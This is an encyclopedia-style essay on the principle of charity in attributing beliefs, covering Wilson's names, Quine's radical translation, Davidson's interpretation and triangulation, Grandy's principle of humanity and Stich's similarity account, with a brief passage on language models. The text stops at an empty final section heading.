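# The principle of charity in attributing beliefs to people, animals and machines

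## What an interpreter must assume in order to attribute a belief

The principle of charity, in the philosophy of mind and language, is the rule that anyone working out what another agent believes should attribute beliefs that are largely true, reasonable or successful, depending on the version of the principle. Philosophers have argued about it since the late 1950s, first in connection with names and the translation of unknown languages, and later as part of a general account of what it is to have a mind. The *interpreter* attributes beliefs to the *subject*, which may be a person, an animal or a machine.

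We use some such rule even in ordinary cases. A woman crosses a kitchen, where an unopened bottle of wine stands on the counter, and opens a drawer. Anyone watching will say that she thinks there is a corkscrew in the drawer. But many other combinations of belief and desire would also explain what she does. She might believe that opening drawers brings rain to Peru, and want it to rain there. In fact, we could pick any outcome and say that she wants it and believes opening the drawer will bring it about. Opening the drawer would then be a sensible thing for her to do.

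In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers states the constraint that allows all these readings. It is roughly that people's actions are likely to satisfy their desires if their beliefs are correct. Given one interpretation that meets this constraint, an interpreter can easily permute the contents of the beliefs and desires to get any number of others that meet it equally well. In an example from Pautz (2021), Sally, a hominid ancestor without language, sees a ripe tomato and picks it. On a perverse reading, she believes that a chunk of mud is there and wants to eat mud. This reading still meets the constraint, because picking the thing in front of her would help satisfy her desire if her false belief were true.

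Sally is looking at something red and round, but an interpreter can count this against the mud interpretation only by assuming that she responds sensibly to what she sees. The philosopher Robbie Williams, in an interview with the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2015), describes arguments that "wild and crazy" interpretations can make sense of an agent's actions even in the light of the evidence.

Watching for longer helps. If the woman takes out a corkscrew and opens the bottle, the lobster looks much less likely. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, which concerns the study of animal minds, Jonathan Bennett calls one-off episodes uninterpretable. He wants the interpreter to look at whole classes of sensory circumstances, and to attribute the belief that P only where the concept of P, and nothing simpler, picks out the circumstances in which the animal behaves in a given way. Philosophers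 dispute whether enough episodes could ever settle the matter without help from charity. In practice, interpreters don't wait for more episodes, but immediately attribute beliefs that bear on the scene and are probably true, and desires that a person might well have in a kitchen.

### Two circles

To believe something, in the philosophers' sense, is to take it to be the case. The word implies neither faith nor doubt, and people seldom think about most of what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Belief and desire are both *propositional attitudes*, which are states directed at a proposition, something that can be true or false. In an example from the same encyclopedia's *Donald Davidson*, believing that there is eggplant for dinner is holding that proposition true, while desiring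 it is wanting it to be true. Philosophers usually distinguish the two by their "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, so someone who believes there is eggplant when there is none is mistaken, while someone who wants eggplant and gets none is not.

Belief and desire produce action jointly. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) explains Sydney's walk to the fridge by saying that Sydney thought there was beer in it and wanted one. Neither the belief nor the desire alone would explain the walk. This makes an interpreter's task difficult, because no single belief or desire has its own characteristic behaviour. Roderick Chisholm made this point in 1957 against philosophers who hoped to define each belief as a disposition to behave in a certain way. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep water off and does not want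 to get wet. A person who enjoys getting wet has the same belief about the weather but leaves the umbrella at home.

An interpreter can infer an agent's belief from its behaviour only by already knowing its desire, and vice versa. This problem, called the belief-desire circle, persists when beliefs and desires come in degrees, because a faint belief with a strong desire can lead to the same choice as a firm belief with a weak desire.

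Asking the subject helps less than one would expect, because what she says depends on what her words mean as well as what she believes. Suppose the woman says "I'm getting the colander" and takes out a sieve. She may have mistaken the sieve for a colander, or she may know what it is and use "colander" to mean a sieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes Davidson, the American philosopher who made charity central to the theory of meaning, describing a speaker's holding a sentence true as a "vector of two forces", meaning and belief. An interpreter observes only the result. In radical interpretation, where the interpreter begins with no dictionary and no knowledge of the speaker's mind, both have to be worked out at once. This is the belief-meaning circle. The belief-desire circle applies too, since people speak because they want something, and sometimes they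 want to mislead.

Charity lets the interpreter work out what the woman means by first assuming something about what she believes. If her beliefs about the objects in front of her are mostly true, her words are evidence of what she means. Once the interpreter knows what she means, her words are also evidence of her less obvious beliefs. The assumption can mislead in a single case, such as when she calls a sieve a "colander". A preference for true beliefs alone favours the reading that she uses the word to mean a sieve. That reading is probably wrong if she has used "colander" in the usual way all her life and the kitchen is poorly lit, but the interpreter can find this out only by considering the rest of what she says.

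### Charles and Caesar

The name "principle of charity" comes from a metaphysics paper that Neil Wilson wrote in 1958-59. Wilson wanted to do without "bare particulars", individuals considered apart from all their properties. He held that if Brutus had all of Caesar's properties and Caesar had all of Brutus's, the world would be exactly as it is. To defend this view, he needed to explain how a name comes to refer to a particular individual, and he approached the problem by asking how anyone would discover whom a speaker is naming.

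Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, gives the example of a man called Charles who makes five assertions using the name "Caesar". He says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar) and was married to Boadicea, the British queen. The interpreter understands all of Charles's other words but knows no Roman history, so she looks for the person who fits by "examining all the individuals in the universe". One man fits the first four descriptions and a different man was married to Boadicea, but nobody fits all five. Wilson's principle selects whoever makes "the largest possible number of Charles' statements true", so the interpreter concludes that Charles is talking about the first man, Julius Caesar.

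The principle also allows the interpreter to say that Charles is wrong about something. Once the interpreter takes the name to refer to Julius Caesar, the remark about Boadicea is a false statement about Caesar, though it could otherwise have been read as a true statement about somebody else. Charity of this kind therefore allows for error and determines what the error is about.

Wilson applied the principle only to names. Siantonas finds no direct argument for it in Wilson's paper, so he offers two. The first is that meaning may follow use, so that the best candidate for the meaning of "Caesar" is whatever most closely fits Charles's use of it. The second is that Charles's assertions may work like tacit stipulations, as if he had said, "Let 'Caesar' refer to whoever conquered Gaul." Both arguments work only if "conquered Gaul" already has a meaning, and an interpreter who starts from nothing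 cannot assume that it does.

Counting true statements is also a crude measure. Saul Kripke argued that "Gödel" would still refer to Gödel even if everything we believed about him were false of him and true of another man. If we counted true statements, the name would refer to the other man. Many philosophers conclude that a name refers to whoever its use traces back to, whatever its users believe. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, extends Wilson's principle from names to a whole language and weighs commitments instead of counting them. If a speaker learned that one of two commitments was false, the one they would keep has more weight. Wilson's original rule, taken literally, cannot handle cases like Kripke's, but Jackman thinks charity can if the interpreter weighs commitments and applies the principle to all of a speaker's words together.

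W. V. Quine popularised the phrase, crediting it to Wilson and using it more broadly. The colander case fits Quine's observation, quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*, that we sometimes take even a neighbour's familiar word in an unfamiliar sense if this makes the message "less absurd".

### Charity in debate

Outside this literature, "the principle of charity" usually means the rule that one should put an opponent's case in its strongest form before answering it. Lander University's *The Principle of Charity in Philosophy* describes a related way of reading, in which readers set aside their preconceptions to reach a coherent, rational and respectful understanding of a text before evaluating it.

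Taking an opponent's argument in its strongest form is good advice for a debater, but it serves a different purpose from charity in attributing beliefs. A debater already understands her opponent's words and knows most of what he thinks. She only has to decide how to take one argument, and she can take it ungenerously if she doesn't mind being unfair. The strongest version may even be one he never thought of, in which case her generosity improves the argument but misrepresents what he believes. An interpreter is trying to report accurately what someone believes, and she applies charity whether or not it benefits him. If the person at the drawer is a burglar, she still credits him with a true belief about where the silver is.

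### What the versions disagree about

People who accept some principle of charity often disagree about what the interpreter should maximise, what justifies maximising it, and whether the principle is a method for finding beliefs or part of what it is to have beliefs.

Wilson thought an interpreter should maximise truth. Siantonas points out that Charles could do well by this standard through luck. He might have memorised eight sentences about Caesar as a boy, four of them false, and then happened to forget most of the false ones. An interpreter who cares about reasonable belief would want to know how Charles came by his opinions. The two standards also give different results in the kitchen example. Suppose somebody moved the corkscrew while the woman was in the garden, and the drawer now holds only spoons. The interpreter could give her a true belief by saying that she thinks there are spoons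 in the drawer and wants one. But nearly everyone would give her the reasonable belief, which is that the corkscrew is still there, even though it is false. A defender of maximising truth can reply that the score covers all her beliefs, and that the spoon reading doesn't explain the rest of her behaviour with the wine bottle. Other philosophers would have the interpreter maximise knowledge, or the success of the subject's actions.

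The modest defence of charity is that people mostly get ordinary things right, so a reading on which they are wildly wrong is probably a bad one. This generalises from experience and might fail for a subject unlike any the interpreter has met. A more ambitious defence holds that a creature no one could interpret charitably would have no beliefs, in which case the principle has no exceptions. One can also argue from the subject's past, since a creature whose beliefs had regularly led it astray would not have kept them or would not have survived. Some accounts offer less argument. Williams's book *The Metaphysics of Representation* makes rationality part of what fixes the content of beliefs, but Pautz remarks that Williams offers "no master argument" for doing so. The theory is supported by the fact that it gives the right results in particular cases.

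Jackman reads Wilson as saying what makes a name refer to its bearer, and reads Quine's early remarks as a translator's rule of thumb. This remaining disagreement determines how much a counterexample can show. An interpreter can keep using a rule of thumb that sometimes gives the wrong answer, but one wrong answer would refute the claim that charity is part of what makes an interpretation correct.

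The second option leads to *interpretivism*, also called interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Siantonas explains the reasoning with a neighbour who uses the word "dog". The philosopher pretends not to know what she means, asks how an ideally informed interpreter would find out, and takes the principles that interpreter would use to be what makes it true that she means dogs. Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known interpretivists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates part of the view's appeal with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if no one has any idea what is in his head. Representationalists disagree with interpretivists about what makes this true. They hold that a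 belief is a representation that the mind stores and uses, so an interpretation could fit everything Rudolfo does and still be false. An awkward consequence of interpretivism is that when two incompatible interpretations are equally good, there may be no fact about which of them gives the subject's real beliefs.

Interpretivism is not restricted to living things, and much of the recent interest in charity concerns language models. A *language model* is a computer program, today a neural network with very many adjustable numerical settings, that takes in text and produces a continuation piece by piece. In *pretraining*, the network predicts each next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it by human writers. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the settings to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Later, in *reinforcement learning*, the model answers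 questions or carries out tasks, human raters or an automatic check score the results, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on theories that tie belief closely to behaviour, or in a borrowed sense of the word. They add that language models might count as believers on a wider range of theories if their internal representations are complex enough. An interpreter who watches a language model open a file can fit any belief to the act by choosing a suitable desire, as with the drawer. The interpreter also cannot assume that the model formed any beliefs it has in the way a person would.

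## Charity as truth and agreement: Quine and Davidson

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine extended Wilson's principle from names to whole languages. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, quotes Quine's maxim for translators that assertions that look startlingly false are "likely to turn on hidden differences of language". If a translation has someone saying something very silly, the translator should suspect the translation before suspecting the speaker.

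Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she might have said herself, and then tests her guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions, with and without rabbits. For this she must recognise a yes and a no, and gestures are unreliable because they vary between peoples. Suppose she keeps hearing "Evet" and "Yok" and can't tell which is which. Quine suggests that she repeat the speaker's remarks back to him. The word he usually answers with is probably "yes". She is already being a little charitable, because she assumes that he will agree with what he has just said.

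According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine limited the linguist's evidence to the speaker's dispositions to assent and dissent in observable circumstances. He preferred to match the sensory stimulation of the linguist and the speaker rather than the rabbits they saw, so a convincing fake rabbit would count the same as a real one. Quine concluded that this evidence leaves the correct translation indeterminate.

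The maxim is strictest for logic. Some anthropologists had credited certain peoples with a "prelogical mentality" that let them accept contradictions. Quine replied by asking how a linguist would find the local words for "not" and "and". A word means "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns the speaker's assent into dissent, and his dissent into assent. A word means "and" if he assents to the compound exactly when he assents to both parts. Suppose he readily assents to a short sentence that the linguist has translated as "p and not p". By these tests he would have to both assent to p and dissent from it, so the linguist has probably mistranslated the word for "and" or the word for "not". Similarly, when someone who speaks our own language answers a question with "Yes and no", we assume that he is taking the question in two senses.

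For most sentences, then, applying Quine's maxim means judging whether the speaker or the translator is more likely to be mistaken. "Not" and "and" require less judgement, because a word would hardly ever pass the tests for translating it as "not" if its speaker calmly accepted contradictions. A speaker who does mean "not" can still get confused by a long sentence.

### From holding true to being true

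Donald Davidson, Quine's student, kept the linguist but changed what she was trying to produce. Quine's linguist compiles a manual that pairs sentences of one language with sentences of another. A reader could learn from such a manual that a Finnish sentence translates a Hungarian one without understanding either. Davidson wanted a theory that states the conditions in the world under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. He borrowed its form from the logician Alfred Tarski, whose definitions of truth yield a statement like this for every sentence of a language:

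> "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

Tarski assumed that the right-hand side translates the left. Davidson couldn't, because translation was what he wanted to explain, so he asked only that the statements be true. But a true statement of this kind can still get the meaning wrong. Because snow is white and grass is green, it is true that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson answered that the interpreter needs a theory of the whole language, which derives the truth conditions of endlessly many sentences from a limited stock of words and rules. A theory that connects "Schnee" with grass will give the wrong truth conditions for "Das ist Schnee" when a German speaker says it while pointing at a snowdrift. The statements must also hold as laws, and the one about grass does not, because "Schnee ist weiss" would be false if snow were some other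 colour, even if grass were still green.

The interpreter still needs evidence that doesn't presuppose what she is trying to find out. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, starts her off with a single attitude, that of holding a sentence true. She can often tell that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what it means or what belief lies behind it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Davidson sets out her reasoning roughly as follows, for a language called K:

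1. A speaker of K holds "Gavagai!" true on Saturday at noon, when a rabbit is visible to him.
2. Speakers of K hold "Gavagai!" true when, and only when, a rabbit is visible to them.
3. "Gavagai!" is true, when a speaker of K says it, if and only if a rabbit is visible to that speaker.

The interpreter extends her finding from one Saturday to K-speakers in general by collecting more cases, as any scientist would. She relies on charity in the last line, where she moves from "hold true" to "is true". Suppose that "Gavagai!" means that a ghost is present, and that speakers of K take every rabbit for a ghost. They would hold the sentence true whenever a rabbit appeared and be wrong every time. Her observations so far fit this possibility, but she sets it aside because she assumes that people are mostly right about what is in front of them.

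Next she breaks the sentences into words and looks for the same words in other sentences. People hold some sentences, such as "2 + 2 = 4", true whatever is going on around them, so she can't interpret these by matching them to circumstances. She has to work out what they mean from their logical relations to other sentences and from words she has already interpreted.

The interpreter first assigns truth conditions that match what the speaker holds true. Davidson calls this a "first approximation", which she then revises. She should make the speaker's sentences come out true as far as possible, but she should also consider simplicity, the likely effects of his upbringing, and what she knows about how people go wrong. If he says "Gavagai!" at dusk as a cat runs through long grass, she can keep the meaning she had and say that he mistook a cat for a rabbit, rather than decide that the word also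 covers cats. Davidson sometimes described the aim as maximising agreement between interpreter and speaker. The encyclopedia describes this as misleading, because the interpreter should attribute a false belief when the speaker's history and circumstances make that more reasonable.

### The ketch and the yawl

Davidson's best-known example involves two people who speak the same language. Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats that differ mainly in how far back the smaller mast stands. You and a friend watch a ketch sail by, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may use "yawl" as you do and have misjudged the position of the smaller mast, or he may have seen it clearly and use "yawl" for boats that you call ketches.

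Davidson thinks that if your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, it is more plausible that he uses the word differently from you than that he has misidentified the boat, because you couldn't explain the mistake. If the boat were far off in mist, you could easily explain a mistake, and you would have less reason to reinterpret the word. Davidson says the purpose of such reinterpretation is to preserve "a reasonable theory of belief". His standard here is reasonableness, although people usually associate him with maximising truth.

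You could also look for more evidence. If your friend calls the next three ketches yawls, and points correctly to the mast when asked, it's hard to deny that he uses the word "yawl" differently from you. If he says "Oh, so it's a ketch" when the boat comes closer, he was mistaken about the boat.

This is easy because you already share nearly all of your language with the speaker. You know what he means by "look" and "handsome", and that he is talking about the boat. Davidson claims that the same principles apply when the interpreter and the speaker share no language. But then she has no working method of translation to which one odd word could be an exception, so she has to assume far more.

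### Coherence and correspondence

In later work Davidson separated two parts of charity. Under the principle of *coherence*, the interpreter treats the speaker as largely consistent and reasonable in what he thinks and does. Under the principle of *correspondence*, she takes him to respond to the same features of the world that she would in his position, and so to have largely true beliefs about it.

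The case for coherence rests on what it takes to have beliefs at all. In Ludwig's example, we would not say that someone believes there is a gun in the desk drawer unless she also believes that guns fire bullets, that drawers open and that desks are solid. If she lacked enough of these beliefs, it would no longer be clear that she had any belief about a gun. We recognise an instance of irrationality, which Davidson called a "perturbation of reason", as a lapse from a pattern that otherwise makes sense.

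Some psychologists have argued that experiments show people to be irrational much of the time. In one well-known task, four cards show E, C, 5 and 4, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The subject must turn over as few cards as possible to check that any card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side. The right answer is E and 4, but many students turn over E and 5. Ludwig replies that the experimenters could identify this as a mistake only because they already took the students to have understood the instructions and to be trying to follow them. The students may also have taken the rule to imply its converse, that an odd number goes with a vowel, which would have given them a reason to look at the 5. Ludwig seems right about what the experiment presupposes, but his reply doesn't settle how much irrationality coherence allows, and Davidson never spelled out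 in general what being largely rational requires.

An interpreter cannot work out what a speaker's words are about from coherence alone. Descartes imagined an evil demon that systematically deceives someone about his surroundings. The victim might reason perfectly and still be wrong about everything he seems to see. The interpreter therefore also needs correspondence, to connect the speaker's beliefs with his surroundings.

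Davidson sometimes worded correspondence as the claim that the speaker mostly agrees with the interpreter, sometimes as the claim that the sentences the speaker holds true are mostly true, and sometimes as a claim about the speaker's beliefs, particularly those his surroundings prompt. Ludwig argues that only the wording about beliefs lets the interpreter escape the circle of belief and meaning. If a speaker's beliefs about his surroundings are mostly true, and he regularly forms a certain belief when a rabbit appears, that belief is probably about rabbits. Knowing only that his sentence is usually true does not tell the interpreter what it means or what he believes.

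### "Charity is forced on us"

Davidson held that an interpreter has to be charitable. To work out what a speaker believes and what he means, each of which depends on the other, she must assume at the outset that the two of them generally agree, even if she ends up disagreeing with him on some points. Two people who quarrel over whether a yawl is handsome already agree that there is a boat on the water, and without many such agreements neither could tell what the other was denying. Davidson thought it meaningless to worry that charity might lead us into massive error, because "there are no mistakes to make" until the interpreter has systematically matched the speaker's sentences with her own.

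This argument shows that the interpreter needs some assumption about the speaker's beliefs, but not that the assumption is true. Ludwig compares it with the assumption that nature is uniform. We can't justify predictions without assuming that nature will go on following the same laws, but Hume pointed out that needing the assumption doesn't make it true. Davidson therefore needed a reason to think that interpretation from scratch must be able to succeed. His reason was that language is public. People use it to communicate, and they can communicate only if others can work out what they mean from what they say and do. He thought it could not be a matter of luck that meanings can be worked out.

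Ludwig grants that language is for communication but denies that this establishes what Davidson needs, which is that any possible speaker could correctly interpret any other, in any circumstances, from public evidence. It might guarantee only that a speaker can be interpreted by someone whose beliefs are mostly true, whose language can express much the same things and who sees the world in a similar way. Ludwig adds that real interpreters, unlike Davidson's, know what human beings are like. They also have similar bodies and surroundings to the people they interpret, so they can guess well what those people are thinking. An interpreter who relies on this knowledge doesn't need charity to be a necessary truth, but she has no guarantee that it will hold for a creature built differently.

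### Could we be wrong about nearly everything?

Davidson concluded from charity that if understanding someone requires finding him mostly right, then perhaps nobody can be mostly wrong. *Davidson and Radical Scepticism* (Pritchard 2013) traces the idea to a 1983 paper in which Davidson wrote that "belief is in its nature veridical". If this is correct, it removes the old worry that most of our beliefs might be false. Suppose a supercomputer feeds a brain in a vat experiences exactly like yours. The brain would seem to have mostly false beliefs, and you can't tell from your experience that you are not that brain. Davidson would reply that no believer can have mostly false beliefs. He didn't claim that this would give us knowledge, since beliefs can be true without being well enough justified.

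An obvious objection is that charity makes the speaker right only by the interpreter's standards. Two people who share many false beliefs will find each other sensible, but their agreement doesn't show that either is right. Davidson accepted that people could understand each other on the basis of shared mistakes, but he denied that this could be the normal case. To explain why, he asked readers to imagine an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what would cause a speaker to assent to any sentence. Using the same method as anyone else, she finds the speaker largely right by her own standards. Since her standards are correct, the speaker really is largely right.

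Pritchard reports several objections to the omniscient interpreter. One is that someone who already knew all the causes of a speaker's assent might not need charity. The epistemologist Michael Williams pointed out that if we were brains in vats, with some apparatus for speaking, the omniscient interpreter would take our words to be about events in the computer. She would credit us with plenty of true beliefs, but not the ones we thought we had. Ludwig, in an earlier paper, imagined an "omnignorant" interpreter who is mostly wrong about the world. If she too must find the speaker in broad agreement with her, then by the same reasoning the speaker is mostly wrong. Davidson can keep his conclusion only by ruling out the omnignorant interpreter, and to do that he would already have to know that people can't be massively mistaken. In 1999 he said he regretted bringing in the omniscient interpreter,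 who "does not advance my case".

A better argument, in Pritchard's view, comes from what Davidson called *triangulation*, in which two creatures react to the same object and then to each other's reactions. When a rabbit runs past two people, a chain of events connects it with each person's thought, including light reaching the eye and activity in the nerves. Triangulation is meant to explain why the thought is about the rabbit and not the light. Davidson compares each person's reaction to a line traced back towards its source. The two lines meet at the rabbit, the cause they have in common. Each person can connect the other's reaction with what he sees himself, and Davidson thought that without this there would be no fact about what either of them was thinking of.

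If so, the simplest beliefs can't be mostly false. As Davidson put it, "in the basic cases the application determines the content of the concept". We don't first acquire the concept of a rabbit and later discover, perhaps wrongly, which things it applies to. For such beliefs to be systematically wrong, they would have to be regularly caused by one thing but be about another, and he thought this impossible in the plainest cases. Since content on this view depends on a history of encounters with these causes, he later denied that Swampman, an imagined duplicate of himself with no past, had thoughts.

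Triangulation answers the objection about agreement better than the omniscient interpreter does, because it relies on the causes of beliefs rather than on anyone's opinion of them. But Barry Stroud and A. C. Genova revived the objection in another form, arguing that Davidson shows at most that we must *regard* belief as mostly true. Pritchard thinks this may be enough. In his later writings Davidson stopped trying to refute the sceptic on the sceptic's own terms and instead offered an account of how thoughts get their content. The sceptical problem doesn't arise on that account, but someone who finds the account unconvincing has no reason to give up the doubt.

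Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to plain beliefs about things like rabbits and rain. A whole community could still be wrong about the causes of disease or what happens after death, as long as its members were right about enough ordinary things for an interpreter to understand them.

### The dog at the wrong tree

If thought requires this kind of exchange with others, animals may not think. Davidson denied that creatures without language have propositional attitudes, meaning beliefs, desires and similar states. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, stresses that this claim is compatible with animals having other kinds of cognition.

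The standard case against Davidson is a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, which Davidson retells in *Rational Animals*. A dog chases the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the cat swerve. It goes to the oak, rears up and paws at the trunk. Nearly everyone would say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

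Davidson asked whether the dog believes that a *cat* went up the tree or, in Ludwig's version of the question, that a furry, whiskered quadruped with pointed ears did. Nothing the dog does seems to favour one over the other. A belief about a cat also requires many other beliefs, just as the belief about the gun did, and Davidson said that we soon reach some that we have no idea how to check for in a dog. He thought that only a creature with language behaves in complex enough ways to support so many attributions, but he recognised that this was not conclusive.

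Davidson put more weight on another argument. He held that a creature can have beliefs only if it can be surprised, meaning that it can discover it was wrong. Someone who reaches into her pocket for a coin and finds none realises that her belief was false. To realise this, she needs the concept of a belief, and with it the idea that things can be different from how she takes them to be. Davidson thought that a creature could acquire this idea only by communicating with others, because an interpreter has a use for the notion of error when making sense of what someone else says. He concluded that a creature without language has no concept of belief, and therefore no beliefs.

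The main reply is that a creature can be wrong without being able to think about being wrong. Ludwig cites developmental research suggesting that young children who can already talk go through a stage in which they can't recognise that they used to have a false belief. If so, they can't be surprised in Davidson's sense, yet they clearly have thoughts. The requirement also has an odd consequence for Davidson's earlier argument, because an interpreter who knew everything would never be surprised and so would have no beliefs.

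Ludwig accepts, for a different reason, that believers need the concept of belief. He thinks they need beliefs about their own actions, and that the concept of an action involves the concept of belief. But he sees no reason why only language could give a creature a use for the idea of error. A creature without language might correct its own past beliefs when it gets new evidence, or explain another animal's odd behaviour as the result of a mistake. Roskies argues that "concept of belief" can mean several things, and that on each reading the psychological evidence from children and animals makes Davidson's argument unsound. His premises are all true only if the phrase changes its meaning partway through, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

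Ludwig also explains how we can say what the dog believes. Our sentences are probably too fine-grained for its beliefs, but several of them can describe the same state equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. Other sentences plainly don't fit, since no one watching the dog would say it thinks the cat has turned into an acorn. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, instead held that the question is moot. He thought the dispute was about whether our concept of belief properly applies to animals, and that more facts about animal psychology would not resolve it.

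## Charity that allows understandable error: humanity and knowledge

Davidson once entertained the idea that nobody has ever really believed the earth is flat, because he suspected that someone so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about it at all. Siantonas replies that some people did believe it, including Democritus, and that Aristotle argued against them. They had no strong reason to think otherwise until someone compared the stars from places far enough apart. Their mistake was understandable, and an interpreter who avoids attributing it to them in order to make more of their beliefs true misreports what they thought. Maximising truth can also lead her to credit people with true beliefs that they had no way to form.

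### The man in the garden

The philosopher Richard Grandy gave an example of this in a 1973 paper on translation. Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party who has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, and Paul has never seen or heard of him.

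Paul is thinking of the man in front of him, and is wrong about both that man's drink and his profession. An interpreter who wants Paul's belief to be true should say that Paul is thinking of the man in the garden, which hardly anyone would say. The sentence Paul uttered is perhaps true by accident, since the only man with a martini is a philosopher. But the interpreter wants to know what Paul believes, and that belief will lead Paul to walk up to the man with the water if he feels like discussing Plato.

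Grandy thought that the main purpose of translation is to predict what people will do. An interpreter translates someone's words, infers beliefs and desires from them, and predicts behaviour from those. She doesn't know the other person's mind in advance, but she knows how her own beliefs and desires fit together and can use them as a model. Under this *principle of humanity*, she attributes the attitudes, including mistakes, that people would have in the subject's place. In Paul's place, we would see a clear liquid in a martini glass and take it for a martini, and we would have no thoughts about a stranger in the garden.

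Siantonas illustrates the reasoning with a bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but thinks he will look clumsy. We can predict that he will dance, because most people would. Suppose instead that we translate his words to mean that he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. We would have no idea what he would do. Grandy considered such a translation useless, even if it fitted everything the man had said so far.

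Davidson's principle of correspondence also has the interpreter imagine herself in the speaker's position, but to find him largely right, whereas Grandy's interpreter expects him to be wrong wherever she would have been. Grandy thought that in Paul's position she would have no belief about the man in the garden, because we hold a causal theory of belief and nothing about that man has affected Paul. From this he derived a causal theory of what words refer to, which goes well beyond a rule for translators. According to Siantonas, Grandy was mainly interested in how to find a good translation, and let his readers decide how far the same principle also determines what makes a translation correct.

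### Comparing the subject with ourselves

Paul is an adult much like his interpreter, but it is harder to say what we would think in the place of a less familiar subject. Quine had described reporting someone's attitudes as a kind of acting, in which we imagine ourselves in their state of mind and say what would then come naturally. He thought we do this even with a mouse, but he warned that "we do not generally know how much reality to hold constant". When we imagine being the mouse, for instance, it isn't clear whether we should still know what a mousetrap is.

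Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, developed Quine's remark into an account of what we mean when we say someone believes something. Suppose you tell me that Andrea believes lead floats on mercury. You are briefly playing the part of someone who asserts that lead floats on mercury. If you had asserted this sincerely, one of your beliefs would have been the central cause of your words. You are telling me that Andrea has a belief *similar* to that one.

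Two beliefs can be similar in how they interact with perception, reasoning and action, in the beliefs that surround them, or in what they refer to. Stich thinks that the context of a conversation determines which similarities matter, as it does with other comparisons. For example, the Soviet Union is more like Canada than Cuba if we are discussing climate, but more like Cuba if we are discussing politics.

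One of Stich's examples is Mrs T, who is gradually losing her memory. She used to believe that President McKinley was assassinated. She still says so, but she has lost most of the beliefs that once went with it. Stich says she didn't stop believing it at any particular point. Her belief has become less and less like ours, and by now we would normally deny that she has it. But suppose she sees her husband apparently receiving painful electric shocks. We tell her that she can stop them by pressing the red button if McKinley was assassinated and the green one if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button. We would then find it very hard not to say that she believes McKinley was assassinated.

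What we say children know or believe shifts in the same way. Two quiz show producers don't want a young girl, Alice, to win the grand prize, and one suggests asking her to complete Einstein's equation. The other, who has interviewed her, objects that she knows that E = mc². This seems natural to say, although Alice knows almost no physics. If the story were instead about someone who needed to use the equation to solve a problem, we would say that Alice doesn't really believe it and has only learned to repeat it.

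In Stich's example, a dog named Fido chases a squirrel down an alley and barks at the foot of an oak. We would ordinarily say he believes that the squirrel is up the tree. But Fido would do the same if he had been chasing a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel, and he has little grasp of the difference between living and non-living things. Once someone points this out, we are less sure that he has a belief about a squirrel. In 1979 Stich had called the question of animal belief moot. He later held that a sentence about what Fido believes can be true in one conversation and false in another, because it makes a comparison and different conversations require different degrees of similarity.

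Stich argues that reports of belief need not all be vague on this view, because the word "similar" can be used very precisely. A gallery visitor who remarks that two portraits are similar means it loosely. An expert who says the same of a Rembrandt and a forgery, after examining them under a microscope, would not have said it if the forger had left out the earrings. Reports about a compatriot's beliefs can be this precise because we share a language and most of our opinions with them, so a small change of wording can make a report false. With a child or a dog, we usually have to settle for a rough similarity.

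Some subjects' beliefs are hard to match even roughly with our own. An anthropologist reported that the Nuer, a people of what is now South Sudan, believe that a cucumber they use in certain sacrifices is an ox. To imagine saying this sincerely, we have to imagine either that we have lost our reason or that a great many of our other beliefs have changed. Either way, we are imagining someone so unlike ourselves that we become reluctant to describe their beliefs in ordinary English. Stich thinks anthropologists do better to keep the people's own terms and explain at length how the beliefs fit together and how people use them.

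This suggests that what a subject believes depends on the interpreter. If our remote descendants have theories very different from ours, they may find that few of their sentences describe our beliefs, just as few of ours would describe theirs. It would be absurd for either side to conclude that the other has no beliefs. Stich avoids this conclusion by holding that only the description of a subject's states depends on the interpreter. On his account, people very unlike us can have belief-like states that serve them well, even if we have no sentences to describe them.

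Stich can give this answer because he takes beliefs to be internal states, which exist whether or not anyone describes them. An interpretivist who adopts the principle of humanity has more trouble, because she makes belief depend on correct interpretation, and counts an interpretation as correct if it gives the subject the attitudes we would have. She could specify that "we" means ordinary human beings, so that the answer no longer depends on who is interpreting. But then a creature would have beliefs only to the extent that it resembled a human being, and it is hard to see why that should be so.

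### What Emanuel can know

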